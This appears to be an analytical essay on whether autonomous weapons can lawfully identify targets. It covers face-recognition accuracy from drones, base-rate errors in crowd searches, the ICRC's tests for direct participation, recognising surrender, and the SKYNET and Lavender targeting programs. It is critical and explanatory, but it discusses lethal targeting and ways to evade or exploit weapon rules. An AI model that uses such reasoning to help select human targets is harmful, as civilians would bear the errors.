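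The best evidence on recognising moving people who don't look at the camera comes from NIST's video tests. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) reports that the lowest miss rate for people walking through a concourse fell from 35% in 2015 to 5% in 2024. For television footage, in which people often face sideways, it fell from 62% to 20%. The evaluation also included faces filmed from far away through a long lens. The software could recognise cooperative people at 300 metres even in heavily shimmering air, but accuracy dropped sharply at 650 metres and beyond.

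The data closest to a drone's view come from BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range), a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Its cameras filmed volunteers from up to 1,000 metres away, from masts and from drones flying as high as 400 metres, at angles of up to 50 degrees. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, a paper by a university team (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025), describes FarSight, which was built for BRIAR and combines face, gait and body shape. When NIST tested FarSight on this footage in 2025, it missed 32% of the people it should have found. Another BRIAR team's system missed 54%, and two commercial systems missed 53% and 66%.

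| Test | View of the person | People on file | Miss rate | False matches allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot search | posed photograph | 12 million | 0.12% | 3 per 1,000 searches |
| Concourse video | walking past cameras | 48,000 | 5% | 10 in 48 hours of video |
| Television footage | often side-on | 935 | 20% | 100 in 12 hours of video |
| BRIAR, tested by NIST | far away or from above, face visible | about 560 | 32% | 1 per 100 searches |
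| BRIAR, tested by Liu and colleagues | far away or from above, face unusable | about 880 | 69% | 1 per 100 searches |

These tests differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but picture quality evidently matters much more than the number of people on file. The mugshot search had about 20,000 times as many people on file as NIST's BRIAR test and a stricter limit on false matches, yet it missed far fewer people. *Data insights covariate analysis IARPA BRIAR dataset multimodal biometric recognition*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory analysis of BRIAR data, partly supports this. It also examined wind, temperature, the sun's heat and turbulence, and found that resolution and distance from the camera best predicted accuracy.

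The last row matters because a man who knows that drones are looking for him can cover his face, and the software then has to rely on his gait and body shape. In their own tests, Liu and colleagues measured each cue separately on people whose faces were visible. The system missed 57% of them using only the face, 76% using only gait and 83% using only body shape. Using all three together, it missed 45%, which is worse than in NIST's test, partly because the reference pictures were different. In an earlier version of the test, software that corrects for shimmering air reduced the share of people missed by face recognition only from 52% to 50%.

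The same system put the right person among its top 20 candidates 95.5% of the time. FarSight might therefore be useful to an analyst who can check 20 faces against other information, but it's a poor basis for a weapon that has to choose one by itself. Even humans find it very hard to identify people in aerial footage, according to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025). FarSight processes seven frames a second on a workstation graphics card, which is more computing hardware than a small drone can usually carry.

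### Why most matches in a crowd can be wrong

Even a good matcher can be wrong most of the time if it examines enough people. To see why, suppose that the weapon examines N people and that a share p of them are the target. The software recognises the target with probability t, its hit rate, and mistakes any other person for him with probability f, its false-match rate. On average it then produces tpN correct matches and f(1 − p)N wrong ones. Dividing the correct matches by all the matches gives the share that are correct:

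share of matches that are correct = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a weapon searches for one man in a town of 50,000 people and examines all of them. It has a 95% chance of recognising him and falsely matches one in every 10,000 other people. On average, it would match about five strangers, plus the target 95% of the time, so he would account for only about 16% of expected matches (0.95 / 5.95). A weapon that struck the first match it found would probably kill a stranger.

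Now suppose the army knows the man is in a particular house with nine other people, and confines the same weapon, with its software unchanged, to that house. With p at 1/10, the top of the fraction is 0.095 and the false-match term is 0.00009, so the match is right about 99.9% of the time.

Hom and colleagues cite a real case similar to the first, in which the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for particular people among its customers. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission banned the company from using such systems for five years, after finding that its system had generated thousands of false matches.

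For a single target, the formula gives odds of t to f(N − 1) that a match is correct, so examining a hundredth as many people does about as much good as cutting the false-match rate to a hundredth. Restricting the search is better in practice because it's usually much easier. Searching only the house instead of the whole town divides the number of people by 5,000. To get the same 99.9% in the town, the developers would have to reduce false matches to about one in 50 million people, and keep them there with bad pictures taken from a moving drone. Even a perfect hit rate would raise the share of correct matches in the town only from 16% to about 17%.

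A better matcher helps a lot when the pictures are good. At one false match per million, the rate NIST uses to rank its one-to-one results, about 95% of matches in the town would be correct. About one strike in 20 would still hit a stranger, and that assumes passport-quality pictures of everyone in town. Matching is much less accurate with drone footage. In one-to-one tests on the difficult BRIAR videos with visible faces, FarSight accepted the right person 83% of the time when it allowed one false match per 1,000 comparisons. In the town, those rates would produce about 50 false matches, and fewer than 2% of all matches would be correct. In the house, about 99% would be correct, so restricting the search can make up for a rather poor matcher.

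The army may also be wrong about where the man is. *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), NIST's plan for its video tests, notes that applications differ in how likely it is that the wanted person is present at all. If he has left town, every match is wrong, whatever the formula gave on the assumption that he was there. A mistake about his location matters less when the weapon searches only the house. If there is only an even chance that he is inside, a match there is still right about 99.8% of the time. If he is absent, the weapon has only about one chance in 1,000 of matching any of the ten people in the house. In this respect the matcher is a useful check on bad intelligence, since a bomb aimed at the house's coordinates would go off whether or not he was there.

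But the example overstates the weapon's reliability by assuming that the nine other people are random strangers. A man at home is likely to be with his family, and Grother lists twins and siblings among the causes of high scores between different people. If one of the nine is an identical twin whom the software can't tell apart from the target, a match in the house is right only about half the time. A brother or cousin would have a smaller effect, depending on the resemblance. The general false-match rate may therefore be least informative in the places where a restricted search would send the weapon.

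A longer search also raises the risk of a false match. In the formula, f is the chance of mistaking a person for the target at any point in the mission, but a test may report the chance per comparison. A drone that circles for an hour may see the same face dozens of times from different angles. If each person in the town had 20 independent chances of a false match at one in 10,000, there would be about 100 false matches instead of five. Repeated looks at the same person aren't independent, so the true number would probably be lower. Requiring several matches in a row before the weapon fires would prevent many of the accidents caused by a single bad frame, but it wouldn't do much to protect a man who resembles the target in every frame.

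So the search needs limits in time as well as space, and those limits have to come from people who know something about where the man will be. An army with no idea where he is can't make up for that by sending a weapon to search everywhere.

### What a correct match leaves open

A correct face match establishes that the man in front of the camera is the man in the photograph, but the decision to attack him still rests on facts that may be weeks old. He may have regained his legal protection since then, for instance by being wounded or captured, or he may be surrendering at that moment. His similarity score would be the same in all these cases because the matcher compares only faces. Recognising surrender requires judging behaviour, which a face matcher doesn't attempt.

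The score also doesn't measure who is near him, and proportionality depends heavily on whether he is alone on a road or at a table with his children. Someone has to settle that before launch or give the weapon another way to check it. Confining the search to the house made the match reliable, but it also meant that nine other people were within reach of the explosion. A charge small enough to kill one person would reduce that danger. Waiting until he goes outside would too, but the weapon may then have to find him in a crowded street.

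Finally, the matcher can't correct the list it was given. If an analyst attached the wrong photograph to a name, or listed an innocent man because of a bad tip, the weapon will look for the wrong person and, if the software is good, find him. Carefully kept databases also contain errors. Grother attributes some of the apparent false matches in the 12-million mugshot test to labelling mistakes, where the software correctly matched photographs of one person who was on file under two identities.

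If one in ten entries on a target list is a mistake and the weapon's matches are right 99.9% of the time, only about 90% of the people it strikes should have been on the list. Perfect face recognition would raise that by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The calculation is the same whether a committee or a computer program compiled the list, but a program can add names much faster than anyone can check them.

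## Can a weapon judge what a person's behaviour means?

A weapon with no named target has to infer from people's behaviour whether it may attack them. Software can probably recognise the most obvious hostile acts, such as aiming a rifle, and the most obvious signs of surrender. But much of what insurgents do looks just like innocent activity, and the weapon's sensors often cannot detect the facts that distinguish the two. Designers can prevent many wrongful attacks by making the weapon wait for an obvious hostile act, but it will then ignore most insurgent activity.

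### A man digging beside a road

Civilians who participate directly in hostilities lose their protection, but the treaties do not define direct participation. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) proposes a definition. The ICRC consulted 40 to 50 legal experts at each of five meetings, but the conclusions are its own and are not legally binding. Under the guidance, an act must meet three tests to count as direct participation.

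1. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people, or destroy things, that the law protects (the threshold of harm).
2. The act must cause that harm directly, in a single step, or be an integral part of a specific military operation that does (direct causation).
3. The purpose of the act must be to cause the harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other (the link to the conflict, or "belligerent nexus").

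Suppose a drone's thermal camera shows a man digging at two in the morning at the edge of a dirt road that army patrols often use. He may be a farmer clearing an irrigation ditch, or he may be laying a bomb.

If he is laying a bomb for the insurgents, he passes all three tests. The bomb doesn't have to go off, because likely harm is enough. Planting it is a direct cause of that harm, whereas the ICRC says assembling or storing a bomb in a workshop is not. The farmer fails the first test because digging a ditch harms nobody.

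But there are more than two possibilities. A man burying a crate of rifles for future use is helping the insurgents, yet the ICRC lists hiding weapons among the general preparations that don't usually make civilians lose their protection. A man who lays a bomb to settle a feud with his neighbour does not meet the third test, because violence unrelated to the conflict is a matter for the police. A man who doesn't know that the parcel he is burying contains a bomb would probably keep his protection too, like the driver in the ICRC's example who doesn't know he is transporting one.

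Whether a civilian may be attacked also depends on timing. A bomb-layer loses his protection when he sets out for the road and regains it once he has put his equipment away and gone back to other things. If he does the same next week, he loses it again. The ICRC calls this the "revolving door" of civilian protection. It doesn't apply to members of an organised armed group whose continuing job is to fight. The army may attack them at any time, so if the man is one of them, attacking him may be lawful whatever he is digging.

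| Fact | Why it matters | What the drone could sense |
|---|---|---|
| What he is putting in the hole | It decides whether harm is likely | Perhaps its size and shape, until he covers it |
| Whether he is planting a bomb or storing parts for later | Storing them is not a direct cause of harm | Perhaps a wire, from close up |
| Who will use the road next | It decides whom a bomb would be likely to hit | Only who has used it so far |
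| Whom he is doing it for | It separates an act of war from a private feud | Nothing |
| Whether he knows what he is burying | An unwitting helper keeps his protection | Nothing |
| Whether it is his turn to water his field | It would explain why he is digging at night | Nothing, though his neighbours would know |
| Whether he is a fighter in an armed group | The army could then attack him whatever he was digging | Nothing, unless it matches his face to a list |

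The army may know some of these things from other sources, such as an informer or its own patrol schedule. A soldier on the spot could find out more by shouting to the man, or by waiting until he leaves and looking in the hole. A drone could mark the place for a bomb-disposal team, which would find out what was in the hole without anyone having to judge the man from a picture.

If doubt remains, the attacker must presume that the man is protected. The ICRC says the certainty required depends on the intelligence available, how urgent the situation is and how much harm a mistake would do, but it doesn't demand the certainty of a criminal trial. A programmer who sets one firing score for every situation ignores these factors, since the right score would be different when a convoy is two minutes away than when the road is empty.

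Some lawyers think the ICRC's tests protect too many people. In *Totality of the Circumstances*, an article on the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, Krebsbach (2017) argues that the tests give humanitarian concerns too much weight relative to military necessity. Under a broader definition of direct participation, the man with the crate of rifles might be a lawful target. Developers therefore have to choose whose definition to use before they can train a weapon to recognise direct participation.

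### Does the weapon need to read minds?

Critics often argue that machines can't make these judgements because they can't understand intentions. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* quotes a 2012 passage in which Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello wrote that telling combatants from noncombatants will often require "the appropriate attribution of mental states". Their conclusion was more cautious than that of many critics who cite them, as they warned only against optimism about robots in places with many civilians until the technology had made much more progress. In *Killing Made Easy*, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey also holds that a weapon facing insurgents would need a "theory of mind", the ability to understand what other people intend and predict what they will do. His examples are insurgents burying their dead and children forced to carry empty rifles.

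Soldiers can apply the law without knowing a civilian's motives, according to the ICRC, which separates the purpose of an act from the state of mind of the person doing it. Its experts agreed almost unanimously that soldiers can't reliably determine those motives during an operation, so split-second decisions can't be based on them. Soldiers should instead ask whether the act, in its circumstances, can reasonably be seen as designed to help one side by harming the other. A man whom insurgents have forced to lay a bomb may therefore lose his protection, even if he opposes them.

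But circumstances can be as hard for a machine to discover as motives. In one of the ICRC's examples, a crowd of civilians blocks a road that an army needs. They aren't taking part in hostilities if they are refugees, but they may be if they are holding up government troops so that insurgents can withdraw. In another example, a woman kept peeking into a building where soldiers had taken cover, to show the enemy where they were. Her conduct counted as participation if the information mattered enough to the attack, but a camera would have recorded only a woman looking into a building. The ICRC wants soldiers to infer the purpose of an act from "objectively verifiable factors", but some of these may not be visible from the air.

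So a weaker form of the objection still holds. The weapon needs information about what people in that valley normally do at night and what else is going on nearby, even if it doesn't need information about what the digging man feels.

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey also objects that programmers have no definition of a civilian to work from. A computer can follow any procedure that someone has written down in full, which Sharkey compares to a knitting pattern. An instruction not to shoot civilians is therefore useless without an exact definition of a civilian, but the 1977 protocol essentially defines civilians as people who aren't combatants.

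This argument is weaker now that detectors learn to recognise tanks from labelled pictures, without anyone writing an exact definition of a tank. Models trained on much of the web have also picked up a good deal of social knowledge, and one might well suggest irrigation if asked why a man would dig at night. But to train software to recognise bomb-laying, someone has to know which of the men in the training footage were laying bombs, and people often can't tell from the footage. Even if a model can list innocent explanations for what a man is doing, the list doesn't establish which of them is true in his case.

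### Could any list of rules be long enough?

Some moral philosophers go further and deny that anyone can reduce right action to a procedure a computer could follow, because people need judgement even to see which rule applies. On this view, no finite rule could settle every case, however much data its designers had.

The digging man shows why that is plausible. A rule might treat digging beside a patrolled road at night as hostile. It then needs an exception for irrigation, an exception to that exception for bomb-layers who open a sluice as cover, and then another for a farmer who opens the sluice and is burying a dead dog. After each addition, there are still cases that the rule gets wrong. The ICRC, writing for soldiers, comes close to the same view when it says that whether preparations for an attack count as direct participation depends on many situational factors "that cannot be comprehensively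 described in abstract terms".

With US Army funding, the roboticist Ronald Arkin worked on what Sharkey calls an "artificial conscience", a set of prohibitions and obligations for robots derived from the laws of war and from rules of engagement. Sharkey discusses an example from a press report on this work, in which a drone is about to strike a car full of terrorists but waits until the car has overtaken a bus full of schoolchildren. This rule is easier to write than to apply, because the drone has to tell a bus full of schoolchildren from a bus full of guards.

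Soldiers also work from finite rules and limited views, and they make mistakes. Sharkey cites a case, reported by the journalist Seymour Hersh, in which the CIA operators of a Predator drone mistook a man in Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden. Their missile killed three people, later reported to be local men looking for scrap metal. If no finite rule is perfect, nobody should promise a perfect weapon, but that doesn't mean a machine would do worse than that crew. The comparison depends on how often people and machines are wrong, and on what they do when a case fits no rule. A soldier with doubts can ask questions or refuse to fire, while a weapon will apply its rule unless someone has programmed it to hold fire in unfamiliar situations, which software is poor at detecting.

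### Who makes the list?

A weapon does not have to judge what people's behaviour means if an army gives it a list of people to find. Heather Roff, in *The Strategic Robot Problem* (2014), asked who or what would compile that list. If officers compile it, the weapon only has to identify the people on it. Software could instead compile it from people's movements, calls and contacts, as Israel's Lavender and the American SKYNET did in rating people as suspects. A machine would then still be judging behaviour, but before the launch and out of sight of whoever launches the weapon. Roff regards drawing up target lists as a strategic task and argues that giving it to a machine would undermine the chain of command.

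A target list drawn up by people can still be unreliable. Operation Phoenix, a US assassination programme during the Vietnam War, had thousands of names on its list. According to Hersh, whom Sharkey cites, South Vietnamese officials had added many of them for personal reasons, such as erasing gambling debts or resolving family quarrels.

A list also doesn't help against civilians who fight only occasionally. In the ICRC's view, forces can't reliably establish whether a civilian who is doing nothing hostile now has fought repeatedly before and intends to do so again, and even when they know his record, they can't reliably predict what he will do next. So they may not attack him at home because of that record, but only while he is committing a hostile act.

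### Waiting for a hostile act

In answering the critics, Wood accepts that telling fighters without uniforms from civilians will be practically impossible while nobody is fighting, but he adds that soldiers can't do it either. Soldiers are supposed to treat people of doubtful status as civilians and hold their fire until they do something hostile, and a weapon could do the same. The protocol also obliges irregular fighters to carry their arms openly during an engagement, and before it while the enemy can see them, so a weapon should have something to detect.

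Wood treats the two remaining questions as object recognition: whether a person is armed, and whether he is pointing his weapon at friendly soldiers or at people the law protects. Wood thinks an autonomous weapon that fires only when both answers are yes is unlikely to hit anyone entitled to protection.

This seems mostly right as a reading of the law. The ICRC's experts noted that forces responding to an attack often lack intelligence about the people they face and have to judge them by their conduct, so they can generally act only while the hostile acts last. Wood's weapon would work the same way. It would have an advantage over a frightened soldier at a checkpoint, who may shoot a driver for braking late. A robot can let the car come closer, because nobody dies if it waits too long to defend itself. That advantage disappears if soldiers are relying on the robot to protect them.

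Recognising a weapon and where it points may be harder than Wood suggests. One of his own examples is a drone that mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Sharkey imagines a little girl killed because she pointed her ice cream at a robot to offer it some. From the air, the main difficulty is size. If a person 1.8 metres tall spans 40 pixels, a rifle one metre long covers at most about 22 pixels in length and only one or two in width. Liezenga and colleagues found that detectors already struggle with whole people and vehicles seen from above, and the direction of a gun barrel is a much finer detail.

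Better cameras would help with that, but not with armed civilians. Wood acknowledges that in failed states and civil wars, civilians may have to carry the same weapons as fighters. His rule protects them as long as they don't aim at anyone. But a householder who points a rifle at soldiers who have come to loot and kill is defending himself, and the ICRC does not count this as participation in hostilities. It says the same of police officers who exchange fire with hostage-takers during an ordinary bank robbery. Each of them is armed and aiming at someone, and if the soldiers are on the same side as the weapon, the householder matches Wood's description exactly. The rule would get such cases wrong, and they may be common where law and order have broken down.

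Wood's hard cases, the lookouts, phone spotters, supply carriers and bomb-layers, cause the opposite problem, because all of them may be taking a direct part in hostilities without needing a gun. In the ICRC's reading, one of several lookouts at an ambush is certainly a participant, even if the ambush would have succeeded without him. A civilian driver who delivers ammunition to an active firing position at the front almost certainly is too. But one who drives ammunition from a factory to a port isn't, and neither is someone who brings food to the same firing position. A carrier's legal status may therefore depend on what he is carrying. Wood's cautious weapon would spare all these people unless it had conclusive evidence, and he admits in a footnote that direct participation covers much more than his two questions.

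In an invented example, insurgents in a valley commit 100 hostile acts in a month: 10 shootings, 20 bomb-layings and 70 acts of watching, phoning or carrying. With this caution, Wood's weapon could stop at most the 10 shootings. To stop more, a commander might also let it fire on people digging beside the road at night if it judges that they are laying bombs. Suppose that farmers dig there 400 times a month, and that the software recognises every bomb-layer and misjudges only one farmer in ten. The weapon could then stop up to 30 hostile acts, but it would also attack 40 farmers, because innocent people far outnumber bomb-layers there, as they do targets when a weapon matches faces in a crowd.

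Wood's rule therefore suits some tasks much better than others. A weapon guarding the gate of a base only has to stop people attacking it, and can safely ignore a man digging five kilometres away. A weapon sent to stop roadside bombs would also ignore that man under the rule, though he might be burying a bomb. Even at the gate, an attacker may aim for only a second or two before he fires, and if he knows the rule, he can keep his rifle under a coat until then.

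### Why nobody knows the error rate

Measured figures would be better than invented ones, but they are very hard to get. NIST can test face recognition because it knows, with few exceptions, who is in each photograph, but an army often never learns what a man beside a road was doing, so it can't check whether a weapon judged him correctly.

After a weapon kills a man digging beside a road, a search team may find a bomb, in which case the strike was probably right, or only a ditch, in which case it was probably wrong. But the explosion may have destroyed the evidence, or the road may be too dangerous to visit. Suppose investigators examine 100 strikes, find that 40 hit real participants in the fighting and 10 hit innocent people, and can't settle the other 50. The share of wrongful strikes is then between 10% and 60%, and an army that counted every unsettled case as a success would report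 10%.

Misses are even harder to count. A later explosion may reveal that the weapon spared someone laying a bomb, but if it spares a man with a phone, probably nobody will ever find out whether he was a lookout.

Even if two armies agreed about everything that happened in a piece of footage, they could still disagree about whether a civilian in it was directly participating in hostilities. The ICRC's experts were divided over whether civilians who build improvised bombs may sometimes count as direct participants, and over when voluntary human shields do. The ICRC itself thinks a civilian who gives fighters physical cover in a street battle may be taking part, but one who stands beside a target to deter an air strike usually isn't.

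Developers can get clean labels by filming actors, but the test then measures how well the software recognises what its developers think bomb-laying looks like, and real insurgents may do it differently. Insurgents also have good reason to cause a concept shift deliberately, by changing their conduct once they work out what the weapon targets. If it strikes people who dig at night, they can dig at noon among the farmers, so even a good estimate of the error rate may soon be out of date. They may also use the weapon's rule against the army that deployed it. Sharkey suggests that an enemy could put weapons on the roof of a school or hospital to trick a robot into killing civilians.

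### Surrender and wounds

Behaviour also matters when the target is a uniformed soldier, who can gain protection from attack at any moment. Under Article 41 of the protocol, soldiers are *hors de combat* if they are in the enemy's power, if they clearly express an intention to surrender, or if they are unconscious or too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. They keep this protection only if they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. The article covers anyone who "should be recognized" as being in one of these states, so failing to notice obvious signs does not excuse an attacker.

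The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that autonomous weapons may be unable to recognise surrender reliably. He thought this mattered more for weapons that operate alone for a long time than for those that strike soon after launch, because the targets of the latter have little time to surrender anyway.

Wood replies that soldiers who want to surrender must make that clear, and that their enemies don't have to guess at secret intentions. The recognised signals include laying down weapons and raising hands, showing a white flag, and announcing the surrender aloud. An aircraft can waggle its wings and a ship can lower its flag. Surrendering also requires giving up the means to fight, so a soldier who shouts that he surrenders while he keeps shooting gains no protection. Wood thinks that machines can reliably recognise such patterns. He cites South Korean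 sentry weapons that, according to 2015 reports, could already order people to surrender and recognise several signs that they had done so.

Surrender should be easier to recognise than bomb-laying, because a surrendering soldier tries to make their intention clear while a bomb-layer tries to hide it. But claims about a sentry gun, which covers one familiar patch of ground, are weak evidence about a drone above a trench. A soldier with a broken arm can't raise both hands. A white flag doesn't look white to a thermal camera, and a drone without a microphone can't pick up a shout. The soldier also has to guess which signals the drone's software will recognise.

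A weapon that holds its fire when soldiers raise their hands will also hold it for soldiers who are only pretending to surrender. Feigning surrender to gain an advantage in an attack is perfidy, which the protocol forbids, but some soldiers may try it. If designers require more evidence of surrender before the weapon holds its fire, they put soldiers who really are surrendering at greater risk.

Wounded soldiers may be unable to signal surrender. The legal test is whether they can still defend themselves, not how badly they are hurt, and some severely wounded soldiers go on fighting. A weapon whose camera shows a soldier lying still would have to determine whether he is unconscious, hiding or taking aim.

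Wood accepts that this is difficult. He again relies on the principle that the law judges people on the information reasonably available to them. This principle, known as the Rendulic Rule, dates from the war-crimes trial of Wilhelm List and other German officers after the Second World War. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and look at a man before they fire, so they have to spare wounded enemies whom the pilot of a fast aircraft strafing the same trench could not have noticed. Wood would likewise set the standard for an autonomous weapon according to its sensors and its distance from the fighting.

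This seems to allow an army to lower its obligations by buying worse sensors. Wood tries to block that conclusion by arguing that combatants have a duty to find out a person's status as far as they can, and that a weapon's limitations restrict where and when they may use it rather than excusing them.

He makes a larger concession in a footnote, that every autonomous weapon arguably needs at least some minimal means of recognising people who are out of the fight. This is because the protocol forbids armies to fight on the basis that there will be no survivors, so a weapon that was certain to kill every enemy soldier would be unlawful. Without such a means, commanders could use the weapon only in ways that spare the wounded by default, for example in a single strike, after which it can't attack the people it has injured. A drone that dives once and explodes would meet that condition, but one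 that circles above the trench and shoots at anything still moving would need software that could tell the wounded from those who are still fighting.

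## What happened when people were targeted by patterns of behaviour?

Armies and intelligence agencies have tried to identify targets from people's behaviour. The United States scored tens of millions of Pakistani phones for signs that their owners were couriers. Israel, according to some of its own officers, scored nearly everyone in Gaza for signs of belonging to an armed group. US drone crews judged behaviour by eye. These cases are the closest thing to a field trial of targeting by behaviour, although none involved an autonomous weapon, because humans authorised the strikes. Behaviour carried some information about who was a fighter, but usually too little to decide whether a particular person was one, and both people and machines misread it.

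### Couriers among 55 million phones

The CIA found Osama bin Laden's hiding place in Pakistan by tracking a courier through his calling patterns, according to The Intercept (2015). In June 2012, a year after bin Laden's death, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) were trying to find other couriers by computer. *SKYNET* (2012), a set of secret NSA slides leaked by the whistleblower Edward Snowden, describes their method. They used only metadata, which showed where a phone had been and what calls it had made or received, but not what was said.

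They scored about 55 million "selectors", identifiers such as phone numbers, that had appeared in Pakistan and never left Pakistan or Afghanistan. One person can have several, so the number of people was probably smaller. The software reduced each selector to 80 measurements of calling and travel habits. Couriers' phones, for instance, connected to more cell sites than most because couriers travel more. A related presentation, which The Intercept describes, listed other signs, including overnight trips, airport visits, frequent swapping of SIM cards and phones that only received calls.

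The analysts had only seven known courier phones to train the software on. To test it, they held back one of the seven, trained on the other six and a random sample of Pakistani phones, and checked how highly the held-back phone scored. They repeated this for each of the seven. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier. Their first method looked for phones close to the couriers' average. To catch half the couriers, it would also have flagged a fifth of everyone else. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, did far better, and adding more training examples improved it further.

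The table applies each false-alarm rate to all 55 million phones. The last column shows how many of the 500 highest-scoring phones the agency had already put under surveillance.

| Method | False-alarm rate when it misses half the couriers | False alarms among 55 million | Already watched, in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking at random | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.64 |
| Closeness to the average courier | 20% | 11 million | not given |
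| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest, extra examples | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

Even with the best of these false-alarm rates, the software would be useless for deciding whom to attack, because couriers are so rare. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, the software would correctly flag 500 of them and wrongly flag 4,400 other people, so only about 10% of its matches would be right. There would have to be 8,800 couriers for half the matches to be right.

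The error rates are also unreliable. With only seven known phones, finding or missing one changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points. The false-alarm rate of 0.008% is eight phones out of the 100,000 in the test. Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that a random forest is a good algorithm, but the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. His point about representativeness seems especially strong. If the seven couriers worked for the same few leaders, each courier hidden in the test would resemble the other six more than they resembled couriers elsewhere.

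The extra training examples raise another doubt, because the analysts picked ones that already fitted the pattern they were teaching the software. They searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", pulled out the phone numbers, and kept the ones with "interesting" travel patterns. With these examples, the false-alarm rate fell, but the results got slightly worse on a measure of how near the top the hidden couriers ranked.

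On one slide, the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed bin Laden. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied "absolutely" to The Intercept. A journalist who visits militants travels and makes calls rather like a courier for them, and metadata can't separate the two because it doesn't record what was said. The US government also appears to have put Zaidan on a terrorism watch list before the software scored him. The analysts took the 21 phones already under surveillance as a sign that they were "on the right track", but agreement with earlier suspicions is weak confirmation if those suspicions could be wrong in the same way.

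How the agency used the scores is disputed, and it declined to answer The Intercept's questions about this. The outlet noted that US forces often chose drone targets partly from phone metadata, and quoted former NSA director Michael Hayden's remark that "we kill people based on metadata". But Hayden wasn't talking about this program in particular, and the slides deal only with surveillance. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine he expected that the software only advised human analysts, "or at least I would hope so". Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also arrived at 99,000 false positives, but noted that nobody outside the agency knew whether it had since refined or abandoned the method.

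The 99,000 is the number of people the first version would have flagged at one setting, not the number attacked, and no one is known to have used a list of that length. The analysts seem to have read the list from the top. Software that finds 21 already-suspect phones where chance would find fewer than one may be quite valuable for choosing whom to look at next. In that use, a wrong guess intrudes on someone's privacy and takes up a few hours of an analyst's time.

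### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of a program called Lavender. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets, according to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' claims. Its training data included some civil defence workers along with militants, so the software may have learned to treat a rescue worker's habits as suspicious.

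Abraham said in late 2025 on the +972 Magazine podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that each score reflected how likely someone was to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. The army chose a cut-off, which he calls arbitrary, and treated everyone above it as a member. One of his sources said this approach favoured quantity over quality. Lowering the cut-off adds targets, but the people added have lower scores than those already targeted, so they are less likely to be members by the software's own estimate.

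The officers said the army approved sweeping use of the list after checking a sample and finding about 90% of it correct. If that held for the whole list, some 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. In a population of more than two million, that is a false-alarm rate of just under 0.2%, almost the same as for the first random forest in Pakistan. Matches in Gaza would be right much more often than in Pakistan because militants were much more common there, perhaps one resident in 60. Likewise, at a given false-alarm rate, a face-matching weapon used in a crowd would be wrong in a larger share of its matches if fewer of the people there were targets.

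The 90% figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. Longreads (2024), quoting Abraham's article, mentions people with "merely a loose connection" to militant groups among the known errors, and checkers could disagree about which connections are loose. The Israeli military treats anyone in an armed group's military wing as a lawful target, whereas the ICRC asks whether the person's continuing job is to fight. A cook in the military wing might therefore be a correct entry by the Israeli standard but a mistake by the ICRC's.

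Some errors came from misidentifying the person rather than misreading behaviour. One officer quoted by Common Dreams said a suspect might have given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", and the army would then bomb that person at home with his family. He thought most of Lavender's mistakes happened this way. Such errors may well have become more frequent after the sample check, because families who flee tend to share and swap phones. The 90% figure from that check would then have been out of date.

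Longreads reports that officers usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. At that pace, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or a little over five working weeks. The check would reveal that a suspect's phone had passed to his wife or sister, but not that it had passed to his brother, which was supposedly the common case. Mistakes could also kill bystanders. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted killing up to 15 or 20 civilians for every junior operative whom Lavender marked, according to a copy of Abraham's article in the AI Incident Database.

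The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied most of this. In a statement to the Guardian, it said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It also denied using any AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition.

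The statement and the officers contradict each other on whether software predicted who was a militant. Their accounts of human review may both be true, because the statement describes what the directives require and the officers described what they did. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is a man has arguably broken the directive, but he has left a record that a human approved the strike.

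Later reporting has added more about the bombing than about Lavender's accuracy. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the army's systems. Some argued that automation had made it easier to generate large numbers of targets, including low-level militants. According to +972 Magazine, Abraham and his colleagues also revealed an internal Israeli intelligence database which implied that 83% of the dead in Gaza were civilians.

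The 83% is the share of civilians among the dead, so it should not be read as Lavender's error rate. That share depends mostly on where the army bombs and how many bystanders it accepts, and hardly at all on how accurately Lavender picks names. Suppose every strike on a flagged man killed him and four civilian bystanders. Civilians would make up 80% of the dead if every flagged man were a combatant, and 82% if only 90% of them were. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of Lavender's accuracy.

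### People doing the same job

The United States has also targeted people by their behaviour without using a scoring program. In "signature strikes", drone crews attacked men because their conduct fitted a pattern associated with militants, without knowing their names. These strikes don't provide a human error rate for comparison, because often nobody established who the dead men were. The Intercept wrote of "many hundreds" of dead civilians and unidentified alleged militants, some of whom may have been targeted because of their phone patterns.

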